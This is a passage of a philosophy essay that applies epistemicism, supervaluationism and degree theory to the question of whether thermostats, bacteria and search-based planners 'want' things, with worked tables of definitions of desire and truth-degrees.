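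In *Vagueness Intuitions and the Mobility of Cognitive Sortals*, Baumgaertner offers a different explanation, that looking for a boundary can move it. Imagine a system that stores 40, 47 and 50 as examples of middle age and counts anyone up to five years outside that range, so middle age runs from 35 to 55. When it classifies a 53-year-old as middle-aged, it adds 53 to its examples, and middle age now runs to 58. If our minds work like this, agreeing that bacterium 33 wants food will make us readier to say the same of bacterium 32. We would then be unable to find the boundary even if it were sharp at every moment. This removes one reason to think that no line exists, without showing that one does.

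### What could put the line at 3.2 seconds

People gave "wants" its meaning by using it, and almost none of them have ever thought about the memory of a bacterium. It is hard to see how their use of the word could make a memory of 3.2 seconds long enough for wanting and one of 3.1 seconds too short. Jackman (2004), in *Temporal Externalism and Epistemic Theories of Vagueness*, makes the same point about "bald". Nothing in how we use that word seems able to separate a man whose 342 hairs average 5.0001 millimetres from one whose hairs average 5.0002. Jackman adds that even if we knew everything about how people use the word, we couldn't imagine how that use would settle the matter. Wright considers this the most basic fault in epistemicism.

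Williamson replies that meaning depends on use in a way too complicated for us to follow. The boundary of "wants" depends on what vast numbers of speakers are disposed to say, and nobody could collect all those facts or work out their combined effect. He compares this with long-range weather forecasting, where a tiny change in one place can make a large difference elsewhere.

The comparison only partly works. Meteorologists can't predict the weather months ahead, but they know a lot about the physics that produces it, and they can wait and see whether it rains. Nobody has any idea what the corresponding laws for "wants" would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that we couldn't even recognise the right function from use to boundaries if we found it, because the only way to check it would be to see whether it gave the correct boundaries. Williamson has shown that our failure to find the mechanism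 doesn't prove that there isn't one, but he hasn't given much reason to believe that there is.

Even if our use of a word doesn't settle its boundary, the world might, since some boundaries may be better candidates than others for the word to refer to. The memory series contains a change that matters to physicists. In a longer paper with the same title, Mayo and Soto (2025) show that if the memory is short, the standard equations for a population of bacteria work well, and the flow of bacteria depends on the local gradient. If the memory is long, those equations break down, and a good model has to track a protein inside the cells as well as the number of cells. But the equations get worse gradually, and how badly they fail depends on how quickly the concentration changes around the cells. So even if wanting begins where we can no longer ignore what is inside the cells, that doesn't favour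 3.2 seconds over 3.1 as the boundary.

When use and the world are evenly balanced between two answers, Williamson treats falsehood as the default, so if nothing makes it true that a bacterium wants food, it doesn't. This rule gives odd results when a word has an opposite. Suppose biologists also called some bacteria "indifferent" to food, meaning that they didn't want it. If nothing made it true that bacterium 31 wanted food or that it was indifferent, the rule would make both claims false. Bacterium 31 would then neither want food nor be indifferent to it.

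Sorensen answers that nothing has to determine where a boundary lies. Everett explains this with Sorensen's example of two toothbrushes sold as "buy one, get one free". Sorensen claims that the customer paid for one particular toothbrush, though nothing makes it the left one or the right one. Most people will probably feel that there is no such fact, so the example clarifies his view without making it much more believable. Williamson (2007), in *Knowledge within the margin for error*, also criticises Sorensen's explanation, so even the leading epistemicists disagree about this.

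Jackman suggests that the way people use a word in the future might settle where its line falls now. In 1650, people used "gold" in a way that didn't distinguish gold from platinum. Chemists could tell the two apart by the time large amounts of platinum turned up in the eighteenth century, so they didn't call it gold. If the platinum had turned up earlier, people might have decided that there were two kinds of gold. Jackman thinks that what people meant in 1650 depends partly on which of these things happened later. Similarly, if biologists one day adopt an exact definition of wanting, that might settle what we mean now. But perhaps nobody ever will. Jackman concedes that we are unlikely to make "bald" precise, and claims only that using classical logic commits us to doing so eventually, which is much weaker than claiming that a line already exists.

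### Whether agency is a natural kind

A hidden boundary may be easier to defend for "wants" than for "bald". Wright accepts that some words have boundaries their users don't know, such as words for natural kinds, the categories that nature supplies. People used "water" long before they knew what water was, and meant it to apply to whatever that stuff turned out to be. By contrast, nobody who says "stand roughly here" means "here" to have a hidden boundary. If we use "wants" as we use "water", for whatever feature explains why people and dogs go after things, then the boundary falls where that feature begins, and our habits wouldn't have to determine whether that is at 3.1 or 3.2 seconds.

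Davoody Beni (2026) proposes such a feature in *Agency as a functional kind*. He argues that agency is a genuine kind, defined by what a system does rather than what it is made of. In his view, its essential property is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of actions, which means an agent can represent what would happen if it did something, even if it never does it. The definition covers both natural and artificial agents.

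Suppose only agents can want things. The bacteria in the memory series compare the present with the past, but none of them works out what would happen if it tumbled now instead of later. By this test, none of them wants food, however long its memory. Among the controllers, C6 clearly passes because it searches through schedules it never carries out. C5 is harder to place because it can forecast the temperature from the heater's output but doesn't compare possible actions.

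This is the most promising reply to the question of what fixes the boundary, because it gives "wants" something to refer to besides our habits. But if scientists can discover the essential property of agency, they may also be able to discover where wanting begins, and the line would no longer be unknowable in the way Williamson describes. Natural kinds also have boundaries that are not perfectly sharp. Williamson himself says it is slightly vague when furze, a spiny shrub, first evolved. A model of outcomes can likewise be more or less accurate and cover more or fewer actions, so we would still have to ask how poor a model can be before it no longer counts.

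There is also a case that agency isn't a natural kind. Engineers, economists and moral philosophers all talk about agents, but something can be an agent in one field's sense and not in another's. Calling something an agent may just be a convenient summary of many separate facts about it, such as whether it keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, has a model of itself and pursues the same goal from one day to the next. The philosopher Derek Parfit took a similar view of personal identity. He thought that once we know how a person's body and memories are connected over time, there is no deeper fact about whether it is the same person.

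Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, likewise describes systems as becoming more agentive along several dimensions. These include better ways to represent goals and work out how to reach them, and better ways to keep representations consistent and behaviour united by a purpose. If these can increase separately, there may be no single natural boundary for "wants" to mark.

Defenders of the natural kind can reply that biology is full of useful categories with blurred edges, and that agency is a real kind if it helps explain what creatures do. They may be right, but a kind in this looser sense wouldn't give "wants" the exact boundary that epistemicists need.

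Some people expect a sharp line for another reason. They think that wanting requires consciousness and that consciousness can't be vague. They must therefore hold that in any series of small steps from a thing that feels nothing to a person, some step introduces the first feeling, and nothing earlier in the series wants anything.

### The verdict on C1 to C6

If epistemicism is true, each controller from C1 to C6 either wants the room to be warm or doesn't. Assume that the timer, C0, wants nothing and that no addition takes wanting away. Then wanting begins at one of the six controllers or at none of them, and exactly one of these seven possibilities is true. Any change happens at a definite point, which may come partway through an addition, for example when the number k that governs C3's memory passes some tiny value.

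So our hesitation over C4 is not evidence that C4 is in a state between wanting and not wanting. A very large number isn't partly prime just because we can't tell whether it is prime. If one engineer says that C4 wants the room to be warm and another denies it, one of them is right, even if neither can ever show it. Wright would say that both may have judged as well as anyone could. An epistemicist can agree, but only Wright allows that there may be no fact about which of them is right.

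Epistemicism doesn't help us decide between the engineers, because it rejects the tolerance premise in both the uphill and downhill arguments. We are left with ordinary uncertainty, which we can express as a probability. Someone might reasonably think it 40 percent likely that C4 wants the room to be warm. That number would measure their confidence, and C4 would still either want the room to be warm or not.

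## A thermostat that learns: supervaluationism and competing definitions of desire

Epistemicists think there is a hidden fact about whether C4, the thermostat that learns, wants the room to be warm. Supervaluationists think there may be no such fact, because people have never settled exactly what "wants" means. Philosophers have proposed several fairly exact definitions of desire, so we can apply each one to the controllers and compare the results.

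### How C4 learns

Many households let the house cool overnight and want it warm again by a certain time. If the thermostat starts heating at that time, the house warms up late. *Setback Thermostat with Recovery Start Time Selected Non-Linearly* (Bird and Uhrich 1991), a Honeywell patent, describes a thermostat that calculates how early to start.

The device stores a number called the lag constant, its estimate of how long the furnace would take to heat the house from 40 degrees Fahrenheit to 80. Each morning it calculates what share of that heating it needs to do. Higher temperatures count for more, because a warm house loses heat faster. Each degree in the forties counts 1, in the fifties 2, in the sixties 4 and in the seventies 6, for a total of 130. Warming the house from 60 to 70 therefore takes 40/130 of the lag constant. If the lag constant is 195 minutes, the thermostat starts the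 furnace 60 minutes early.

Once the room is warm, the thermostat divides the number of minutes it was late by the same share and adds the result to the lag constant. If it was 30 minutes late, the lag constant rises by 97.5 minutes, and the next morning the furnace starts 90 minutes early. The patent's rule therefore corrects the whole error at once. A more cautious device would correct only part of it, in case somebody had left a window open. If the house always cools to 60 and the target is always 70, we can write the rule more simply:

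new lead time = old lead time + r × minutes late

Here r is the learning rate. The patent's rule has an r of 1, and a device with an r of 0 never learns. Suppose C4 has an r of 0.5, the household wants 70 degrees at 6:00, and the house really needs 90 minutes to warm up:

| Morning | Lead time (minutes) | Furnace starts | Room reaches 70 | Minutes late | Next lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
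| 1 | 60 | 5:00 | 6:30 | 30 | 75 |
| 2 | 75 | 4:45 | 6:15 | 15 | 82.5 |
| 3 | 82.5 | 4:37½ | 6:07½ | 7.5 | 86.25 |

By the sixth morning, the room reaches its target temperature less than a minute late. Real thermostats take about as long to learn. Honeywell writes in the T8665A owner's manual that the thermostat "learns from experience" and adjusts to the house in four to eight days. Nest thermostats take a few days, according to Google's *Learn about Early-On*.

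### Raising the learning rate from zero

We can get a sorites series by raising r one millionth at a time. Thermostat 0 has a learning rate of zero, thermostat 1 has one of one millionth, and so on up to thermostat 500,000, which is C4. Kagan and colleagues' test for agency had a problem at the start of a series like this, where learning begins sharply but makes no visible difference. With these thermostats, we can work out how much learning it takes to make a visible difference.

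Thermostat 1 changes its lead time by only about two thousandths of a second a day, which adds up to 13 seconds over 20 years. If it checks its clock once a minute, it will start the furnace at 5:00 every morning for all 20 years, just as thermostat 0 does. The first device to heat the house differently is thermostat 5, which starts the furnace a minute earlier from its nineteenth year on.

So wanting need not have a sharp boundary, even if learning does. Thermostat 5 isn't a much better place for the line than thermostat 1, since an earlier thermostat would have been the first to make a difference if these devices lasted 30 years. People who think that wanting requires learning will probably say that it requires *enough* learning, and a supervaluationist can agree without specifying exactly how much is enough.

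### Truth on every precisification

The philosopher Kit Fine gave the classic statement of supervaluationism in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). He treats vagueness as "deficiency of meaning" and illustrates it with an invented word, "nice". A number is nice if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. These rules leave 13, 14 and 15 open. Each way of completing the rules without contradicting what they already settle is a precisification. "20 is nice" is true on every precisification, so it is supertrue. "14 is nice" is true on some and false on others, so it is neither true nor false.

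Precisifications also have to respect links between borderline claims, which Fine calls penumbral connections. He imagines a blob whose colour is on the border between pink and red, and which is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink", "the blob is red" and "the blob is small" are each neither true nor false. "The blob is pink and small" is also neither true nor false, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be both. The status of an "and" sentence therefore doesn't depend only on the status of its two halves. Supervaluationism can explain this, because no precisification makes the blob both pink and red, while some, but not all, make it both pink and small.

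The learning thermostats have connections like this too. Suppose that a thermostat that wants something would still want it if it learned faster, at least up to a rate of 0.5. Then thermostat 2,000 wants the room to be warm on every precisification on which thermostat 1,000 does. "If thermostat 1,000 wants the room to be warm, so does thermostat 2,000" is therefore supertrue, even if it is indeterminate whether either wants anything.

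### Four definitions of desire

For the controllers from C0 to C6, we can use definitions of desire as precisifications of "wants". Here are four conditions, each of which might be what it takes for a device to want the room to be warm:

- **Set point:** it holds the temperature near a target. This is close to the cybernetic sense of "goal" that Levin adopts.
- **Stored information:** it uses a record of how its earlier heating turned out. The one bit of memory in an ordinary thermostat's switch doesn't count.
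- **Reward:** its behaviour changes according to how well earlier behaviour worked. This is a loose version of the theory in Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), which defines wanting something as using representations of it to drive reward-based learning.
- **Predicted outcome:** it chooses what to do by predicting which action will warm the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a similar theory, that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to bring it about. The two match if we count a forecast as a belief.

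Since each controller keeps the features of the one before, a device that meets one of these conditions passes it on to all the later ones:

| Device | Set point | Stored information | Reward | Predicted outcome | Does it want the room to be warm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 (timer) | no | no | no | no | definitely not |
| C1 (thermostat) | yes | no | no | no | indeterminate |
| C2 (second loop) | yes | no | no | no | indeterminate |
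| C3 (memory of error) | yes | yes | no | no | indeterminate |
| C4 (learning rule) | yes | yes | yes | no | indeterminate |
| C5 (predictive model) | yes | yes | yes | no | indeterminate |
| C6 (search over plans) | yes | yes | yes | yes | definitely |

C4 meets three of the definitions and C1 only one, but a supervaluationist treats both as indeterminate, because only agreement among all the definitions counts. Some claims about the devices in the middle are still definitely true. "If C3 wants the room to be warm, so does C4" is true in every column of the table. The converse is false under the reward definition, which C4 meets and C3 doesn't.

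The results change if we add a stricter definition. On the pleasure-based theory, to want something is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be so and displeasure in its seeming not to be. If none of the controllers feels anything, the new column contains seven noes, and it becomes indeterminate whether C6 wants the room to be warm, where before it definitely did. C0 still definitely wants nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, note that artificial systems would seem to have no desires if this theory is right and such systems can't be conscious. They doubt the theory because they find it conceivable that someone could have moral desires that move them to act out of duty without any pleasure.

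A strict reading of Schroeder has the same effect. Pober (2024) explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* that a reward system calculates the difference between the reward it expected and the reward it received, and uses this to make a kind of behaviour more or less likely in future. C4 measures how late the room reached its target temperature, and uses this to work out which way to change its lead time and by how much. A reward learner would have to try different start times, score the result each morning and repeat the start times that scored well. If wanting requires learning of that kind, C4 does not qualify, and neither do C5 and C6 unless somebody changes how they learn.

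Removing a definition can only make the results more definite. Without the set-point column, for example, C1 and C2 definitely want nothing. A supervaluationist's verdict on a particular device therefore depends heavily on which definitions are acceptable.

### A line with no location

Wanting begins at C1, C3, C4 or C6, depending on which of the original four definitions is used. On every definition, some device wants nothing while the next one wants the room to be warm, so it is supertrue that such a pair exists. But no claim that the line falls at a particular step is supertrue, because none is true on all four definitions. For example, the line falls between C3 and C4 only on the reward definition.

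This gives the supervaluationist an answer to each form of the sorites argument. The chain of conditionals from C0 to C6 has six steps of the form "if this device wants nothing, neither does the next one". Two of them, from C1 to C2 and from C4 to C5, are true on every definition. Each of the other four is false on exactly one definition, so it is neither true nor false. The argument is valid, but four of its premises aren't true. The tolerance premise is false on every definition and therefore simply false.

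Fine gives two reasons why people are still tempted to accept the sorites premise that no single step makes the difference. First, any particular stopping place looks arbitrary. This has nothing to do with vagueness, since it also seems that no single straw could break a camel's back. Second, the claim that there is a line is true on every precisification, but the step that makes it true varies, so we look for one step responsible and don't find it.

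If we add the pleasure-based definition and none of the controllers feels anything, then on that definition no step from C0 to C6 turns a non-wanter into a wanter. The claim that some step does so is therefore no longer supertrue. We can restore its supertruth by extending the series to the householder, who wants the room to be warm on every definition. The supervaluationist's solution, like the original sorites, needs an undisputed case at each end.

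Many people find it hard to accept that something exists when nothing in particular is it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that supervaluationists distinguish two claims:

1. It is true that there is a step at which wanting begins.
2. There is a step of which it is true that wanting begins there.

Supervaluationists accept that "some system in the series is the first that wants something" is true, but deny that any particular system can truly be called the first. They say that only the second claim would give "wants" a sharp boundary. Epistemicists accept both claims. Critics suspect the supervaluationist of saying one thing and meaning another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the supervaluationist asserts that, for some number *n*, somebody was a child when *n* days old but not a day later, then adds that of course there is no sharp threshold for childhood.

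Fine compares vagueness to ambiguity. Suppose John went to the river bank but not to the bank where he keeps his money. "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true whichever bank we mean, though "John went to the bank" is true in one sense and false in the other. The philosopher Michael Tye objects that an ambiguous sentence isn't true just because it would be true once we said what we meant. Fine also thinks the comparison is imperfect. He likens an ambiguous word to several pictures laid on top of each other, and a vague word to an unfinished picture with notes in the margin on how to complete it. We can reasonably call the unfinished picture realistic if every way of completing it would be realistic.

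Rosanna Keefe, who also defends supervaluationism, admits that it is counterintuitive for an existence claim to be true without a true instance, but thinks the theory does better overall than its rivals. The table makes such a claim a little easier to accept for "wants", since it shows the step that each definition picks out. We still have to accept that "there is a line" is already true, even though nobody has chosen a definition.

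### What goes wrong with "definitely"

Fine's theory leaves ordinary logic almost untouched until we add the word "definitely". A sentence of the form "definitely P" is true if P is true on every precisification, and false otherwise. This makes the following argument valid, because if its premise is true on every precisification, so is its conclusion:

C4 wants the room to be warm.
Therefore C4 definitely wants the room to be warm.

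In classical logic, if Q follows from P, then "if P then Q" is a logical truth. But "if C4 wants the room to be warm, then C4 definitely does" isn't. On the reward definition, C4 does want it, yet it doesn't definitely want it, because it fails the predicted-outcome definition. Contraposition, the rule that if Q follows from P then "not P" follows from "not Q", fails as well:

C4 does not definitely want the room to be warm.
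Therefore C4 does not want the room to be warm.

The premise is true and the conclusion is indeterminate. Reasoning by cases also breaks down. C4 either wants the room to be warm or doesn't. If it does, it follows that it definitely does, and if it doesn't, it follows that it definitely doesn't. Classical logic would then let us conclude that C4 isn't a borderline case, whatever the table showed.

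Williamson considers these departures from classical logic a serious drawback. Fine accepts them and replaces the first rule. As long as "definitely" is not itself vague, Q follows from P exactly when "if definitely P, then Q" is a logical truth. Michael Dummett proposed a different definition of validity that avoids the problem, but Williamson has other objections to it. Delia Graff Fara argued in 2003 that similar failures occur even without the word "definitely", if arguments may also rely on penumbral connections.

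A supervaluationist can use the failure of contraposition to explain why "we can't say that this machine definitely wants anything" doesn't imply "this machine doesn't want anything". This is useful in practice because the mistake is easy to make.

Fine can also answer Williamson's argument that denying a sharp boundary leads to a contradiction. The argument relies on the principle that "C4 wants the room to be warm" is true if and only if C4 wants the room to be warm. Fine accepts this principle for a weak sense of "true" that is exactly as vague as the sentence. But he thinks "true" ordinarily means "definitely true", and in that sense the principle fails for borderline cases. This avoids the contradiction, but many philosophers consider the principle one of the most basic facts about truth and will be reluctant to give it up.

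### Borderline cases of borderline cases

Supervaluationists replace the line between wanting and not wanting with two lines, which separate the indeterminate cases from definite wanting and from definite not wanting. Those lines look too sharp as well. Suppose we make "learns enough to want something" precise by choosing a minimum learning rate, and any minimum up to 0.1 is acceptable. Then thermostat 100,000, whose learning rate is 0.1, definitely learns enough, but it is indeterminate whether thermostat 99,999 does, even though a difference of one millionth in learning rate should not matter that much.

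This is higher-order vagueness. Fine says that if Herbert is a borderline case of a bald man and James has slightly fewer hairs, James may be a borderline case of a borderline case. His formal solution is to choose an acceptable set of precisifications, then an acceptable set of such sets, and so on for as many levels as needed.

Mark Sainsbury didn't think that adding levels would help. In *Predicates Without Extensions*, Teller recounts his argument that even an endless series of levels divides everything into three groups: the things a word is absolutely definitely true of, those it is absolutely definitely false of, and everything else. Nothing in the way we speak marks such sharp divisions. Sainsbury also pointed out that only "appropriate" precisifications count. "Appropriate" is itself vague, so supervaluationists rely on some of the vagueness they set out to explain.

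Fine saw much of this difficulty in 1975. He wrote that either the levels stop somewhere and leave a precise boundary, or the set of acceptable precisifications is itself vague, so that what our words mean is an "intrinsically vague fact". Later, in *The possibility of vagueness*, he described supervaluationism as a view he "had previously advocated" and proposed that vagueness concerns how a word applies across a range of cases, not to any single one.

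Some philosophers deny that higher-order vagueness exists. Diana Raffman observes that people don't ordinarily talk about borderline borderline cases. Others reply that people also rarely say "a million million" because it is confusing, but the phrase still has a meaning.

Competent speakers disagree about whether C1 is a borderline case of "wants". Levin would accept the set-point definition, which makes C1 at worst a borderline case, but Searle thinks it is a plain fact that thermostats have no mental states. It is also unclear which devices learn. C3 adds a little to its burning time after a cold cycle, and C4 adds a little to its lead time after a late morning. These rules have nearly the same form, so someone could reasonably count C3 as a learner and put a "yes" in its reward column. C3's verdict would stay the same, but the reward definition's line would move from C4 to C3.

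### One word to sharpen, or rival theories of one thing

The table presents the four definitions as equally good ways to make one word precise. But people who defend theories of desire usually think only theirs is right, and they argue by counterexample. On the simplest action-based theory, to want something is just to be disposed to bring it about. But a woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter and doesn't want to. Pober describes Warren Quinn's similar case of a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it.

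A supervaluationist can make sense of some of these arguments. A precisification has to be correct about the clear cases, and the woman clearly doesn't want to stutter, so the simplest action-based theory isn't an acceptable way to sharpen "wants". We can test the four definitions in the table the same way. A hungry newborn clearly wants milk and presumably doesn't compare plans for getting it, which counts against the predicted-outcome definition. If C1 clearly wants nothing, we have to drop the set-point definition too.

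With only the other two definitions left, C0 to C2 definitely want nothing, C3 is indeterminate, and C4 to C6 definitely want the room to be warm. A thermostat anyone can buy would then definitely want something. People who find this absurd will say that C4 is another clear case of not wanting, and will use it to reject the remaining definitions. So people who seem to disagree about definitions may actually disagree about which cases are clear.

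Schroeder's disagreement with his rivals goes further than this. He thinks desire is a natural kind, and that we have to find out what it is by investigating what causes the actions, feelings and other things we associate with wanting. He believes that in people this cause is the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system. Carolyn Morillo agrees about the system but identifies its activity with pleasure, and so concludes that desires are episodes of pleasure. Experiments bear on this question, unlike the question of whether 14 is "nice" in Fine's sense. Rats that have lost their reward systems can apparently still enjoy tastes, which counts against Morillo.

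Pober accepts the natural-kind approach but thinks Schroeder identifies desire with the wrong state of the reward system. In a later version of the theory, which Schroeder developed with Nomy Arpaly, people want what their reward system treats as a reward when they get it. Pober argues that they want what the system predicts will be rewarding. He gives the example of Marge, who is disgusted by the idea of frog legs until she tries them and loves them. The theories also disagree about addiction, so we can't treat them as two equally good ways of speaking. On Schroeder's theory, drugs distort an addict's predictions but not their desires, which may make them less responsible for taking the drugs. If Pober is right, those distorted predictions are the addict's desires.

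If one of these theories is right, it may be definitely false that C4 wants anything, even though C4 meets several other definitions of desire, and our uncertainty about it is ordinary ignorance. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take roughly this approach to artificial systems, working out what each of the main theories of belief and desire implies and giving weight to the fact that most of them agree. If we are unsure which theory is right, C4's meeting three of the four definitions is some evidence that it wants the room to be warm. If the theories are just precisifications, the number it meets matters only when it is all or none.

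The natural-kind approach depends on desire being a single kind, and critics doubt that Schroeder has found it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his theory implies that a creature could want sunny days without being pleased by them or moved to do anything about them. A critic reviewing *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Schroeder confuses the ordinary meaning of "reward" with the psychologist's technical one. The reviewer also finds it strange that, for Schroeder, a hungry child reaching for a roll wants it only as a means to keeping blood sugar and the like near their set points.

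What we call desire may also turn out to be two or more different things, just as "jade" covers two minerals. Pober says that a scientific term should be eliminated if it turns out to cover two kinds. That may be good advice for neuroscientists, but the rest of us will go on saying that people want things. Supervaluationism lets us keep the word "desire" by calling a claim true if it holds for every kind the word might pick out.

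On holistic theories, no single feature is essential, and wanting something means having enough of the features we associate with desire. If we treat the four columns of the table as such features, wanting begins at C1 if one is enough, at C3 if two are needed, at C4 if three are needed, and at C6 if all four are. The four definitions put the line at the same places, but here there is only one theory, and the disagreement is over the word "enough". C4 has three of the four features, and no further experiment on thermostats or dopamine would settle whether three is enough.

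## A machine that plans: degree theory and measures of goal-directedness

A supervaluationist calls both C1 and C4 "indeterminate", although C4 meets three of the four definitions of desire and C1 only one. For a degree theorist, "C4 wants the room to be warm" can be truer than "C1 wants the room to be warm" without being completely true. This view suits people who think wanting builds up gradually as a system gets better at predicting and planning.

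Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe such a build-up in *The Road to Wanting* (2025), on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call behaviour "wantlike" if it steers toward a particular outcome despite obstacles. A rock rolling downhill doesn't qualify, but if an object kept changing course on the way down to avoid getting stuck in ravines, they would say it behaved as if it wanted to reach the bottom.

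A thermostat's behaviour is only slightly like wanting. If its thermometer sticks at 67 degrees Fahrenheit, it keeps running the heater no matter how hot the house gets. It doesn't predict what the heater will do, search through possible actions or learn from the result.

Yudkowsky and Soares then turn to the digger wasp *Sphex*, which drags a cricket to the entrance of her burrow and goes inside to check for problems before pulling it in. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the check, the wasp dragged it back and checked again. Fabre reported the same result forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. This second wasp looks more purposeful because she behaves as if she has learned that her routine isn't working, though Yudkowsky and Soares admit that she may just have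 been following slightly more flexible rules.

Their next example, which they acknowledge is speculative, is a beaver. A beaver may have a general aim of stopping leaks, picture what more twigs would do in a particular place, and look for a different kind of twig if the first ones are rotten. They write that as a mind gains more of this machinery, its behaviour gets "more and more wantlike".

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that planning is useful long before it reaches the human level, because large brains use a lot of energy and mice would otherwise have kept brains the size of a spider's. This is a good reason to think a little planning helps a mouse, but it doesn't follow that a little planning makes it slightly true that the mouse wants cheese. An epistemicist could accept everything they say about wasps and beavers and still hold that wanting begins at one exact point along the way.

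### Looking one more move ahead

The thermostat, wasp and beaver differ in many ways. To get a series that varies only one thing, imagine a program that moves a toy mouse around a large grid with a piece of cheese on one square. On each turn the mouse moves one square up, down, left or right. Planner 0 chooses at random. Planner 1 checks the four neighbouring squares, moves to the cheese if it is on one of them, and otherwise chooses at random. Planner 2 can find cheese two moves away, and so on up to planner 100, which goes straight to any cheese within 100 moves.

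These programs would be easy to write. No computer could check all 4¹⁰⁰ sequences of 100 moves one by one, but most of them lead to the same squares. On an open grid, only 20,201 squares lie within 100 moves of the mouse, and the planner needs to check each square only once.

Planners 50 and 51 choose differently only when the cheese is exactly 51 moves away. Even then, planner 50 has at least a one in four chance of moving into range by luck on its next move. It is hard to believe that a planner starts to want cheese when its search is extended from 50 moves to 51.

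Suppose planner 0 wants nothing and planner 100 wants the cheese. Anyone who denies that planner 100 does can extend the series by adding whatever they think is missing, as they could with the bacteria.

### How small shortfalls add up

Degree theorists give each sentence a number from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). Suppose "planner n wants the cheese" is true to degree n/100, so "planner 30 wants the cheese" is true to degree 0.3. On the standard version of the theory, the degrees of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, so "planner 30 doesn't want the cheese" is true to degree 0.7.

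The uphill sorites argument goes from "planner 0 doesn't want the cheese" to "planner 100 doesn't want the cheese" through 100 conditionals. The logician Jan Łukasiewicz proposed a rule for how true a conditional is. If B is at least as true as A, "if A then B" is completely true. If B is less true than A, then:

degree of "if A then B" = 1 − (degree of A − degree of B)

In the conditional "if planner 30 doesn't want the cheese, neither does planner 31", the first half is true to degree 0.7 and the second to degree 0.69, so the conditional is true to degree 0.99. The other 99 conditionals are also true to degree 0.99. Each step lowers the degree of truth by 0.01, so after 100 steps the conclusion is true to degree 0.

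Degree theory explains how an argument can look harmless at every step and still end in an absurdity. None of the conditionals is completely false, so nobody has to find the step where wanting begins. The losses of truth don't have to be equal. If the degree of wanting rose evenly from 0 to 1 between planners 40 and 50, ten conditionals would be true to degree 0.9 and the rest completely true, but the shortfalls would still add up to 1.

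The tolerance premise combines all the steps into one sentence. On the standard version of degree theory, a claim about every planner is as true as its least true instance, so the tolerance premise is true to degree 0.99. Ordinary logic therefore leads from one completely true premise and one almost completely true premise to a completely false conclusion.

The philosopher Dorothy Edgington avoids this by giving her degrees, which she calls "verities", the structure of probabilities. According to Decock and Douven (2017), a verity measures how close a sentence is to clear truth. It doesn't measure anyone's confidence. An epistemicist who is 40 percent sure that C4 wants the room warm is unsure about a hidden fact, but a verity of 0.4 would remain even if we knew everything.

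Edgington's solution uses a result about probability from Ernest Adams. A sentence's improbability is one minus its probability. In a valid argument, the conclusion's improbability is never greater than the sum of the premises' improbabilities. Ten premises with a probability of 0.9 each can therefore lead to a conclusion with a probability of 0.

Each step in the series of planners can be read as denying that the line between wanting and not wanting falls there. If a total verity of 1 is spread evenly over the 100 places where the line might fall, each denial has a verity of 0.99. The conjunction of all 100 denials has a verity of 0, because the line has to fall somewhere. The tolerance premise is that conjunction, so it is completely false on Edgington's rules, although it is almost completely true on Łukasiewicz's.

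Decock and Douven point out that Edgington doesn't explain where verities come from or why they should behave like probabilities. They suggest deriving verities from how our concepts relate to one another, using a theory that represents concepts spatially. Colours are easy to arrange in such a space, but there is no agreed space that runs from feedback control to wanting.

Edgington also denies that verities are new truth-values, and suggests that her theory and the classical one describe the same thing without competing. *Verities and truth-values*, a chapter on her theory, rejects that suggestion because classical semantics conflicts with plausible principles about how the two descriptions fit together. If that is right, a degree theorist can't reconcile the two theories simply by saying that verities describe the same facts in finer detail.

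### "It wants the cheese and it doesn't"

On the standard version of degree theory, an "and" sentence is as true as its less true half, and an "or" sentence is as true as its truer half. Planner 50 wants the cheese to degree 0.5 and fails to want it to degree 0.5, so "planner 50 wants the cheese and doesn't want it" is half true. On Edgington's theory, that sentence has a verity of 0, as any contradiction does. The two theories disagree about several other sentences too:

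| Sentence | Standard rules | Edgington |
|---|---|---|
| Planner 50 wants the cheese and doesn't want it | 0.5 | 0 |
| Planner 50 either wants the cheese or doesn't | 0.5 | 1 |
| Planner 40 wants the cheese and planner 60 doesn't | 0.4 | 0 |
| Some planner doesn't want the cheese but the next one does | 0.5 | 1 |

The third row is a serious problem for the standard rules. If deeper search never takes wanting away, planner 60 must want the cheese if planner 40 does, so the sentence should be completely false. The standard rules make it partly true because they calculate its degree of truth only from the degrees of its two halves, regardless of how the halves are connected. They would similarly make it partly true that Fine's blob is both pink and red.

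Edgington gets the third row right, but her last row has a difficulty that supervaluationists also face. It is completely true that wanting begins somewhere in the series, yet for any particular planner, the claim that wanting begins with that planner has a verity of only 0.01.

Psychologists can check whether people really treat such contradictions as false. In 2011, Alxatib and Pelletier, in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, reported showing 76 undergraduates a picture of five men in a police line-up. The men appeared to be 5′4″, 5′7″, 5′11″, 6′2″ and 6′6″ tall, and stood in mixed order. For each man, the students marked four sentences "true", "false" or "can't tell". Their answers about the man of 5′11″ were:

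| Sentence | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

In the third row, nearly half the students accepted a contradiction. This seems to favor the standard rules over Edgington's, but a sentence that 45 percent of people call true isn't necessarily true to degree 0.45. The standard rules also imply that the whole sentence can't be truer than either half, yet far more students accepted "tall and not tall" than accepted "not tall". Of the 34 who called the contradiction true, 11 said that both halves were false and only one said that both were true.

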